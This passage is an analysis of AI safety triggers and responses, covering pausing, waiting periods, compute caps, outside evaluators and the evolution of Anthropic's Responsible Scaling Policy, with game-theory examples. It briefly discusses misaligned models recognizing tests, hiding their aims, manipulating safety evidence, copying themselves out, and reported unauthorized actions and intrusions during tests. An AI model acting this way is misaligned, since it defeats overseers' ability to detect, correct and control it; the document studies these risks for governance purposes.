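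AISI's pause is a good example of a trigger with a clear way to switch it off. But the pause also stopped some tests that might have revealed other dangerous models. A rule that halts all work after any incident could leave people knowing less about the next one.

Incidents work well as triggers in the slow misalignment world, where weaker models fail first, and for cyberattacks in the slow misuse world. They are a bad trigger for biological weapons, because the first incident could be the catastrophe. In a fast takeoff the response may come too late, and if the model is misaligned, the company may never notice the incident. False alarms are fairly rare, since something did happen, but people may blame a model's aims for an incident caused by a badly designed test.

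### Failure to make a safety argument

The remaining kind of trigger fires unless the developer shows that a model is safe enough. Anthropic moved in this direction in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. Its current policy recommends that all leading developers make a "strong argument" that they have contained each danger, but Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard if other developers don't.

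Such a trigger can fire very early, before a developer trains or uses a model. It also works better in the zone of ambiguity, since a developer that doesn't know whether a model is dangerous can't prove that it's safe. But someone has to decide how strong the argument must be. Anthropic accepts that one organization's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February 2026, shows how the trigger can misfire. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the argument inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with unclear questions and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it. But METR agreed with the conclusion,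 because its own tests and the model's record in use suggested that the risk was very low.

If METR had been the judge and could consider only Anthropic's argument, the trigger would have fired on a model that METR considered safe. The burden on Anthropic would have been small if it only had to collect better evidence, but much larger if it had to withdraw the model in the meantime.

A convincing argument can also be wrong. In the fast misalignment world, AI systems may produce much of the research behind such an argument. Anthropic's policy calls for very high standards of evidence at that point, because a misaligned model might have manipulated the results.

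### Six triggers in four worlds

The table sums up how each trigger would do. The entries are judgments based on the evidence above.

| Trigger | Slow misuse | Slow misalignment | Fast misuse | Fast misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | Early, but needs regular updates | Early, but unrelated to a model's aims | Soon out of date | Soon out of date |
| **Capability tests** | Good, though slow for biology | Fair, but can miss hidden behavior | Good only if tests are very frequent | Poor if the model recognizes them |
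| **Pace of progress** | Little use at a normal pace | Little use at a normal pace | Useful, but hard to time | Useful, but visible mainly inside the company |
| **Incidents** | Good for cyberattacks, poor for biology | Good | Late | Possibly too late or hidden |
| **No convincing safety argument** | Good, with more false alarms | Good with an independent judge | Good if required before each new use | Best of the six, if the evidence is trustworthy |
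| **Review dates** | Good | Good | Gaps may be too long | Gaps may be too long |

No trigger works well under all the views. A missing safety argument comes closest because it doesn't require anyone to detect the danger first, but it needs a trustworthy judge and some limit on false alarms. A trigger based on the pace of progress adds the most when progress is fast, which is when triggers based on incidents and review dates are weakest.

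### Acting on probabilities and safety margins

A developer can have good reason to act before it is sure there is danger. If a response has a downside of *C* and would avert harm of *H*, it is worthwhile on average when the probability of danger is above *C*/*H*. With a downside of 1 unit and an averted harm of 20, that threshold is 5 percent.

At exactly that cutoff, 19 alarms out of 20 are false. Responding to those 19 loses 19 units in total, which equals the net gain from responding to the one true alarm. That may be worthwhile, but the developer must explain in advance that most alarms will look mistaken afterward. Otherwise people may stop trusting the trigger after a few false alarms.

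Anthropic's decision in November also relied on a judgment about the future, though not on an explicit probability. Central banks had better results with inflation forecasts a year ahead than with forecasts four years ahead. A trigger based on expectations should therefore have a stated time horizon, and the developer should record its forecast so that others can score it later.

A safety margin triggers the response before AI reaches the dangerous level. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* sets the dangerous level at AI that triples the pace of software progress, and the early warning at AI that doubles it. The warning lasts until the pace triples. That might take a year, but if it takes a month, there is only a month to respond, a problem Forethought acknowledges.

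A margin set as a fixed level makes the developer start its response a year early in the slow case and a month early in the fast one, so the burden is greatest where people need the margin least. Setting the margin in months of preparation time avoids this, but requires a forecast of the pace of progress. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold buffer of effective compute, which the company dropped in 2024 because it didn't think the science of testing could support a precise figure.

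### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof can matter more than the number in the threshold. METR's main benchmark estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, gives different answers under three rules for a threshold of 2:

| Rule | Does the trigger fire? |
|---|---|
| Act only when the evidence shows a speed-up of at least 2 | No, because the interval goes down to 1.5 |
| Act when the best estimate is at least 2 | No, but only just |
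| Act unless the evidence shows a speed-up below 2 | Yes, because the interval goes up to 2.8 |

The three rules would agree more often if measurement improved, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that research-related abilities are getting harder to measure. As the interval widens, the last rule causes more false alarms and the first rule misses the danger more often. Requiring proof of safety therefore suits a response that causes little disruption, as in Anthropic's biology case. If the response is a long halt, the same rule could stop work until someone knows how to run a good enough test.

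### Combining several signals

Suppose a developer watches three signals. Each misses a real danger 30 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time, and their errors are independent.

| The response starts if | Danger missed | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one signal fires | 3% | 27% |
| At least two fire | 22% | 3% |
| All three fire | 66% | 0.1% |

A developer could bring forward a review after a single signal and require two signals before taking a more disruptive step. Most false alarms would then take up only some staff time.

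But the signals may fail together. If there is a 20 percent chance that a model fools all three, a rule that acts when any one of them fires still misses about 22 percent of dangers, instead of the 3 percent it would miss if they failed independently. Three tests that the same model can recognize are therefore much less useful than combining a test, a measure of pace and an incident report from another organization. Measures of pace have their own errors, but comparing growth rates cancels any constant error in the level, as with the output gap.

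One sensible combination would require developers above a compute threshold to defend their models at regular reviews. A faster pace or a serious incident would bring the next review forward. This covers both slow worlds fairly well, and it adapts to a fast takeoff as long as the measure of pace keeps up. It is still weakest against fast misalignment, where nearly every signal comes from inside one company.

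### Outside measurement

Outsiders can reduce one important error, a developer's reluctance to conclude that it has crossed its own threshold. METR caught weak arguments in February's risk report and a public statement in August that understated the acceleration. Its reviews also guarded against false alarms, because METR agreed both times that the immediate risk was low.

However, outside measurement takes time. METR published its view of the July 15 models 16 weeks after that date. Outside measurement also depends on access. During METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. For an October review of the misalignment section of the August report, METR's evaluators could use only the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's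 Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

A false alarm from an outsider could delay a safe model or damage a company's reputation, and the investigation could expose secrets that help rivals or thieves. An evaluator that raises too many alarms may also lose its access. METR noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect whether companies work with it again.

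Anthropic's policy guarantees an outside review only when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the research threshold, and the company decides whether a model is past it. This is circular if the review is meant to check whether the company has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's independent trust can request a review earlier, and the company has voluntarily invited METR in, but for that check outsiders need a right to look before the company says it has crossed the threshold.

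## Which responses work under all the views?

A trigger is useful only if it leads to a response that works. Developers and governments have roughly eight responses to choose from: safeguards on public use, protection of model weights, limits on use inside the company, staged access, published risk assessments, outside evaluators, a slowdown and a complete halt. A company can put some of these in place in a day, while others take years to build.

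### Safeguards on public use

A developer can make a public model less useful to attackers by blocking dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections are a well-documented example. Anthropic's 2023 policy assigned stricter levels to more capable models. The ASL-3 rules for public use mainly target people with fairly modest resources and expertise who want chemical or biological weapons. To meet these rules, Anthropic developed classifiers, separate AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers.

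Anthropic published the policy in September 2023 and activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. It found them feasible, and some other developers have since added similar classifiers for biological weapons. But this record covers only a narrow subject and attackers with limited resources. Anthropic left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined, and later warned that it might be impossible for any company to meet them alone.

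Classifiers also have to improve as models do. In November 2026 Anthropic held back new models because its classifiers weren't yet good enough for them. Developers can catch up between releases in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one they may fall further behind with each model.

These safeguards offer little protection against a misaligned model inside the company, but they do little harm there. They use some computing power and turn away some legitimate biologists.

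### Protecting the weights

RAND's 2024 report on model weights describes five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber agencies. According to the report, SL5 is "currently not possible" (as quoted by Anthropic), and companies will probably need help from the national security community.

A leading spy agency can recruit employees, tamper with equipment before it arrives and use software flaws nobody else knows about. A company can tighten its own systems, but it can't vet staff the way a government can, and it rarely has intelligence about planned attacks.

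Even the lower levels of security are hard to reach. Parrack thinks leading developers are not on track to withstand a state attacker (*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). Westover writes that even well-meaning hackers could currently steal a company's algorithmic ideas (*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, 2026). Anthropic has set a goal of pursuing "moonshot" security research, but describes such goals as nonbinding.

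Better security helps under all four views. It helps keep attackers from stealing models, and controls on what can leave the company's network also make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself out. However, security measures make researchers' work slower and more awkward, and they can't stop a misaligned model from doing damage with access the company has given it.

### Limits on use inside the company

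A developer can reduce that danger by restricting what its own staff do with a new model. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait that starts when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. The wait covers only research aimed at making future models more capable, so staff could still use the model for safety research. Häggström (2026) quotes the promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and considers the wait hopelessly short.

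Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate how much time such waits would buy:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
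|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't confirm each other.

The delays are modest because research continues with the previous model. Suppose that model allows research at a fraction *f* of the speed the new one would. Over *n* generations, a wait of *w* days then loses about:

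*n* × *w* × (1 − *f*) days

With six generations, a 60-day wait and *f* at two thirds, the total delay is 120 days. In a slow takeoff, each model is only a little better than the last, so *f* is close to 1 and the wait delays progress very little. When each model speeds up research a lot, *f* is lower and the same rule delays progress more. A waiting period is therefore unusually well suited to people who disagree about takeoff speed.

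Lifland's estimate, however, assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. If it applies only to a "significantly" better model, a company could avoid the wait by advancing in steps too small to count.

A waiting period mostly helps against misalignment, because it gives testers some time with a model before the model works on its successor. It does nothing about attackers who use a model after release, and a model that can hide its aims for two weeks may still pass the tests.

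### Staged access

Another option is to choose who gets a new model first. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too powerful for public release, according to The Next Web. Anthropic later made a similar decision about Mythos 5, but released Fable, a version of that model with safeguards, to the public. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* says that the week before Fable's release, President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before everyone else.

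Staged access is quick to set up and gives defenders a head start, and its main drawback is delayed sales. But the safety of the public version depends on its safeguards. The Center for AI Safety warns that Fable, too, could pose national security risks if users could easily get around its safeguards.

Giving defenders early access to a model works best against hacking in a slow takeoff. If takeoff is fast, defenders may have too little time to repair much, and if the model is misaligned, early access remains risky.

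### Risk assessments and outside evaluators

A published risk assessment reduces harm only if it leads someone to act. Writing one can help the company itself. Anthropic says an early report on its safeguards, from May 2025, improved its understanding of the risks.

When progress is fast, regular reports have the same weakness as review dates. Leicht (2026) asks in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* what could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027. Amodei's proposed law would avoid fixed dates by requiring an assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally. Companies would still need enough time to do each assessment properly.

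Outside evaluators can notice a problem before the next report. In September, Amodei promised to give an outside team continuing access much like an employee's, and compared the arrangement to supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic had brought in METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture by the end of November.

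Evaluators are a small burden compared with a delay, and they can see dangers inside a company that the public can't. But they can't stop a model unless they or a regulator have the authority to. Amodei wants the government to be able to block releases, training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk. Leicht doubts that even embedded evaluators could keep up if AI systems were rapidly building their successors.

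### From the employees' letter to Amodei's essays

Many people in the industry now want the option of "pacing", which means running AI research below its top speed without stopping it.

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). The letter asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed the letter, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

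Amodei went further in a September essay, after the summer's acceleration and the attacks by OpenAI's models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar aims could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He called for embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

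The November essay outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace frontier AI development as a whole. For the last part, Amodei was open to having a regulator either limit the computing power that companies use for AI research or block models that reach a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers blocking because it rewards companies for making safer models.

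Westover disagrees, comparing the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than expected. Nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe, so companies under pressure might get weak safety arguments approved and carry on. Westover also thinks a company that slows down now gives rivals better evidence of its intentions than one that promises to stop later.

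A limit on computing power avoids some of these judgments. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes audited disclosures of how companies use their chips and a cap on the share used to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

In one illustrative example, a company initially devotes 64 percent of its computing power to this kind of research. If, as Gan assumes, the pace of research varies with the square root of the computing power behind it, cutting the share to 15 percent would reduce the pace to √(15/64), or about 48 percent, of its former level.

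Leicht thinks companies could game such caps fairly easily, for example by relabeling research, since some safety work also makes models more capable. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) suggests combining a cap with a waiting period, because the cap slows research immediately while the waiting period helps more over time.

### What Anthropic paused in November

In the essay of November 30, Amodei also announced three decisions that news reports often ran together:

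| Decision | What Anthropic held back | What it left alone | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models, including some planned launches | Models already on sale, and training and internal use of new ones | Until its misuse classifiers improve, with no date given |
| Limit on internal use | Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Limited use and testing | While it continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls |
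| Training delay | Pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model | Other research, and access to current models | At least six weeks, from November to January |

The release pause had begun by November 30. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes it as covering new advanced models. The six weeks apply to the training delay, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei on that delay. Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

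The release pause keeps new models from attackers who rely on public access, but does nothing about a misaligned model inside the company. The training delay addresses theft and misalignment, though its effect may be tiny. In Lifland's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its chips for the next stage. Outsiders can't easily rule that out. But Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier. If they stay in those roles, the move could matter more than the six weeks.

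### Does a delay make AI safer?

The main argument for pacing is that people need time to make AI safe and can now use that time well. Amodei describes current models as an almost endless source of insight into what goes wrong. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, would spend the time on understanding how models work internally, independent auditing, stronger controls, and preparing society for biological attacks.

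Gan shows why slowing research isn't enough on its own. In Gan's model, some of the danger comes from each gain in capability, however long it takes, and the rest builds up every month that people use a dangerous AI system. Slower research leaves the first kind unchanged and adds to the second, unless safety research makes each month less dangerous.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that gaining the new abilities adds 12 units of danger and each month of exposure adds 1. Over 18 months, the total is 30. If a slowdown stretches the period to 24 months, the total rises to 36, so the slowdown helps only if safety research in the extra time cuts that total by more than a sixth.

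In Gan's own scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying stronger models. Slowing capability research as well, for the same loss to customers, lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point. If customers give up more, slowing research becomes more attractive. These results suggest judging a pause partly by how much safety work the company adds.

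### Would rivals catch up?

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Parrack replies that computing power is the more important American advantage, with the United States leading China by about nine to one. One leading US developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The developer could then use part of that advantage for safety and still keep up.

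Racing also causes delays. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Lifland and colleagues point out that slower US progress would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less advanced.

These replies make a limited slowdown look feasible for the United States, as long as China doesn't obtain many more advanced chips. They are less convincing for longer delays. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China.

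### Would progress just continue in secret?

Outsiders notice when a company stops releasing models, but they may not know whether its research continues. A pause limited to public releases could therefore look cautious while the most dangerous work goes on.

The best response is to limit the pace of the research itself. A waiting period and a cap on research computing both apply inside the company, and embedded evaluators and audits of company records could verify compliance. A release pause without such checks offers little to people who mainly fear misalignment.

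### Would defenders have to wait?

Slower progress delays better tools for defenders. Blocking releases could also leave people with an outdated idea of what AI can do, which is one of Westover's objections.

Leicht argues the opposite, that slower progress would give defenders time to catch up, because they may still be dealing with the effects of Mythos when a similarly capable model becomes freely available for download. Both points can be right, since defenders benefit from early access to existing models and from a delay before attackers have anything better. Slowing research while giving trusted defenders the current models would help defenders in both ways, except where people fear that the current models are themselves misaligned.

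Fist and Khan also propose moving computing power and staff from dangerous research to defense and useful products. AI could then spread through the economy at full speed even if the strongest models arrived later.

### Would regulation protect the biggest companies?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes companies that bend regulation to their own benefit. Large developers can pay for auditors and evaluators and withstand months of delay more easily than a new competitor can, and they know most about what the rules should be.

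Some of Amodei's proposals don't fit that charge well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes proposals to let states pass stricter safety laws and to keep companies liable for harm even when they follow the federal rules. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would also mostly restrain whoever is ahead. Approval based on a safety argument is more open to abuse, because regulators might treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

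Sacks's position may also be closer to pacing than the label suggests. Leicht reads Sacks's skepticism about self-improving AI as an argument for shifting computing power to products and away from a process that might get out of control. A cap on research computing would cause this shift.

Fist and Khan worry about bad regulation too, but conclude that the government should prepare early. If it waits for a crisis, frightened politicians may choose something much blunter, such as the proposed ban on AI data centers. They suggest defining in advance which automated research is dangerous enough to slow, so that people with different forecasts can agree on one rule.

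### A full stop

Some people think slowing down is not enough. Häggström compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where it is sensible to stop the car. The researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that the danger already makes it irrational to work on stronger models at a leading company, and that if one company stopped, others could follow more easily. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate with China. If negotiations failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

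Amodei rejects stopping AI development, but would support it if he concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Leicht thinks it would be a blunder to halt and later resume in a worse position.

If every leading developer stopped training, it would offer the strongest protection in the fast misalignment world but also delay the most benefits. In a slow takeoff, stopping too early would leave researchers without the stronger models whose failures they need to study. If only careful developers stopped, the danger could grow. One company can stop training within a day, but an agreement between countries could take years.

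### Eight responses in four worlds

These entries are judgments based on the record and arguments above.

| Response | Time to put in place | Slow misuse | Slow misalignment | Fast misuse | Fast misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards on public use** | Months or years | Good | Little effect | Good if ready in advance | Little effect |
| **Weight security** | Years for the highest levels | Good | Useful | Very useful | Useful, but can't prevent harm from inside |
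| **Internal limits** | Days, plus time to build monitoring | Some use against insiders | Good | Some use, by slowing research | Among the best |
| **Staged access** | Days or weeks | Good against hacking | Can spread an unsafe model | Useful, but the head start is short | Can spread an unsafe model |
| **Risk assessments** | Weeks or months | Useful | Useful | Soon out of date | Soon out of date |
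| **Outside evaluators** | A few months | Useful | Useful | Useful if always present | Useful, but may not keep up |
| **Slower pace** | Weeks if voluntary | Small benefit | More time to study failures | Time for defenders, if rivals slow too | Potentially large, if it covers internal research |
| **Full stop** | Days for one company, perhaps years for all | Costly, with little gain | Costly, with fewer models to study | Helps if rivals stop | Best if all stop, possibly harmful if not |

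Weight security, outside evaluators and internal limits help under every view of the main danger, so the case for them doesn't depend on settling which view is right. Internal limits help least against misuse by the public.

Safeguards on public use help against misuse and do little harm under the other views. Published risk assessments are most useful when progress is slow, and are mostly harmless otherwise if the company leaves out details that would help rivals or thieves.

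Staged access, a slower pace and a full stop can each help if one view is right and hurt if another is. So can a pause on releases alone, if the company uses the time to speed up internal research. A commitment that includes any of these responses needs a clearer trigger, because people have more reason to disagree about whether to use them.

### What must be ready before the trigger

If a protection takes *P* months to prepare and people get only *W* months of warning, where *W* is less than *P*, it arrives *P* − *W* months late. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections 20 months after its first policy, although it didn't spend all that time building them. It had embedded evaluators in place less than three months after promising them. A waiting period needs almost no preparation.

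With two years of warning, a company could start work on security, classifiers and internal monitoring after the trigger. With three months, protections that took 20 months to build would arrive 17 months late. To be ready for a fast takeoff, a company therefore has to include the slowest responses, such as these three, in its permanent minimum protections. Quicker responses, such as longer waits, narrower access and shifts in computing power, can start after the trigger.

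As in the earlier scoring example, a floor of safeguards is worth having if the trigger is likely enough to fire late. Many of these safeguards also help under several threat models, and Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 suggests that at least some of them are practical.

### Keeping false alarms cheap

The pauses of summer 2026 show how a company can respond without shutting everything down. After its July incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, along with outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of this training had resumed by September 1, but some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff reviewed them or updated the monitoring. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in one type of training.

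Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. Each reassigned team could return to its old work only after meeting security criteria the company had set in advance.

Suppose investigators need four weeks to tell whether an alarm is real. A full stop costs 10 units a week, and a partial restriction costs 2. If the alarm is false, starting with the restriction costs 8 units instead of 40. The company saves the difference only if it can lift the restriction and pick up where it left off, so it matters that a response is reversible as well as graded.

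The restriction is a worse choice than a full stop if it leaves too much danger in place. Suppose the alarm has a 20 percent chance of being real, and a real danger does *h* units of harm a week under the restriction but none under a full stop. Over the four weeks, the stop loses 32 more units than the restriction but prevents an expected 0.2 × 4 × *h* units of harm, so it is the better choice when *h* is above 40.

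A committee that fears a fast takeoff should therefore strengthen the first step or shorten the investigation. If a much more capable model could arrive within four weeks, the company could at least stop using the suspect model for research immediately, while customers kept access to the older models.

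## Will a developer keep the commitment when rivals do not?

A promised response protects people only if the developer carries it out when the trigger condition is met. By then a rival may be close behind, and keeping the promise may look much less attractive than it did when the developer made it. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

### Why a good promise can be hard to keep

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain. It could announce that it will never pay for dams there. But once people have built houses, dams become the best choice and the government pays for them. Builders can foresee this, so they ignore the announcement.

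Robert Barro and David Gordon applied the idea to central banks in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983). A central bank can raise employment for a while by letting prices rise faster than people expect. If π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expect, a simple version of the bank's loss is:

*L* = ½π² − 4(π − πᵉ)

If people believe the bank's promise of zero inflation and the bank keeps it, the bank's loss is 0. If they believe the promise and the bank chooses 4 percent, the loss is −8, which is better for the bank. But once people expect 4 percent, that rate no longer surprises them, and the loss is 8.

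The bank's reputation gives it some reason to keep its word. Suppose people distrust the bank for one year after a broken promise, and the bank gives a loss next year 80 percent of the weight of the same loss now. Breaking a promise of zero inflation gains the bank 8 now and loses it 6.4 later, so nobody would believe that promise. The strictest promise the bank would keep is about 0.44 percent inflation. The bank does better with this weaker promise than with a promise of zero inflation that it would break.

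AI developers face a similar temptation. In this invented example, a trigger has gone off at two companies, and each must pause or continue. The numbers measure how well one company does, and the other's results mirror them.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 8 | 1 |
| **Company continues** | 10 | 4 |

Both companies would promise to pause, since each gets 8 points if both pause and 4 if neither does. But when the time comes to pause, continuing earns a company 2 points more than pausing if its rival pauses, and 3 more if its rival continues. By then, the company may also have received the early benefits of its promise, such as public goodwill and recruits who care about safety.

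Now suppose that breaking the promise costs *F* points in fines or lost trust, and that the company thinks its rival will pause with probability *b*. Pausing is then the better choice when:

*b* > 3 − *F*

The company pauses whatever its rival does if *F* is above 3, and always continues if *F* is below 2. Between 2 and 3, it keeps its promise to pause only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to pause too. At 2.5, for example, it must think the rival is more likely than not to pause.

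### When an escape clause helps

A promise with no exceptions can force a company into a foolish choice, so people may doubt it. In *Monetary Policy Strategies* (1989), Robert Flood and Peter Isard proposed a compromise in which a central bank follows a simple rule in normal times and departs from it after unusually large shocks.

Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) works out how large the penalty for using the exception should be. In the model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, but it can overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. The banker acts freely after small shocks. After a large one, the banker gives way just enough to avoid being overruled. The best penalty is above zero, because otherwise the banker's independence would mean nothing, but low enough that the government could accept it in an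 emergency.

Suppose an AI developer loses 10 points by keeping a promise under ordinary competition, and 60 points by keeping it when a reckless rival is about to cause a disaster that the developer could help prevent. If the developer loses 30 points by invoking the escape clause, it will keep the promise under ordinary competition and invoke the clause in the emergency. If it loses only 5 points, it will invoke the clause in both situations.

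Outsiders also need to be able to check whether the emergency is real, or the company can declare one whenever the promise becomes inconvenient.

Escape clauses can also bring about the situation they are meant to handle. Maurice Obstfeld showed this for exchange rates in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (1997). If people expect a country to devalue its currency, they demand higher wages and interest rates, which makes it harder for the country to avoid devaluing. In AI, a rival that expects a careful company to use its escape clause has less reason to slow down. If the rival keeps going, it meets the clause's condition.

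### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented test of these ideas. Over three years, the promise became weaker and the exception grew:

| Version | Promise | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release whenever safety measures fall behind | An "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose reckless scaling is about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent |
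| 2.0, October 2024 | Not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | No separate exception |

GovAI describes how the exception widened between the first two versions. The 2023 clause covered a very rare event, while a single careless competitor could satisfy the 2024 one. To use the later clause, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and invest significantly in pressing the US government to regulate. These requirements were a real deterrent, since few companies want to announce that their product is dangerous, but Anthropic would have decided for itself whether the condition was met.

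Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of invoking the clause. It had always reserved the right to revise the policy, which amounts to an escape clause with no stated condition. Under the current text, Anthropic's board must approve changes in consultation with the company's independent trust, and Anthropic must publish them by the day they take effect.

Smaller revisions had already shown that a company can adjust a promise close to when it takes effect. In May 2025, the month Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, it released version 2.2, which no longer required security against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger at that level came mostly from many users getting around the safeguards, and only slightly from the few employees able to steal a model. The argument is sensible, but the timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic had come to understand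 the risk better or had missed its target.

Anthropic has also reported its own lapses in its first year under the policy. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the general promise to pause. It also made protection against theft by state-level attackers an industry-wide recommendation that Anthropic no longer promised to follow alone. The company now sets out protections one level ahead instead of two.

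The new version left out radiological and nuclear weapons and cyber operations. Anthropic didn't explain why, and GovAI guessed that the company no longer expected these risks to lead to a catastrophe. Cyber operations had only been under assessment in the old policy. Still, five months later Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests.

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, an official responsible for the policy, a channel for anonymous complaints and a yearly outside review of whether it follows its own procedures. It added regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it describes as ambitious but achievable. If Anthropic cites the risk from other companies' models as part of its reason for going ahead, its board and trust must approve the risk report.

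Version 3.0 also contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
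| A competitor has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Under its new policy, Anthropic promises no delay in the most likely case, in which it is roughly level with a competitor whose protections are weak or unknown. The old policy started from strong protections and let Anthropic lower them if rivals were careless. The new one starts from weaker protections and requires stronger ones only if rivals adopt them or Anthropic is clearly ahead.

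### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument against pausing alone was that it would let less careful competitors set the pace and leave Anthropic unable to do safety research. It also cited ambiguous test results and slow government action.

Staying near the front matters to Anthropic's wider strategy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, those companies become more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company but admits that leading also speeds up the field.

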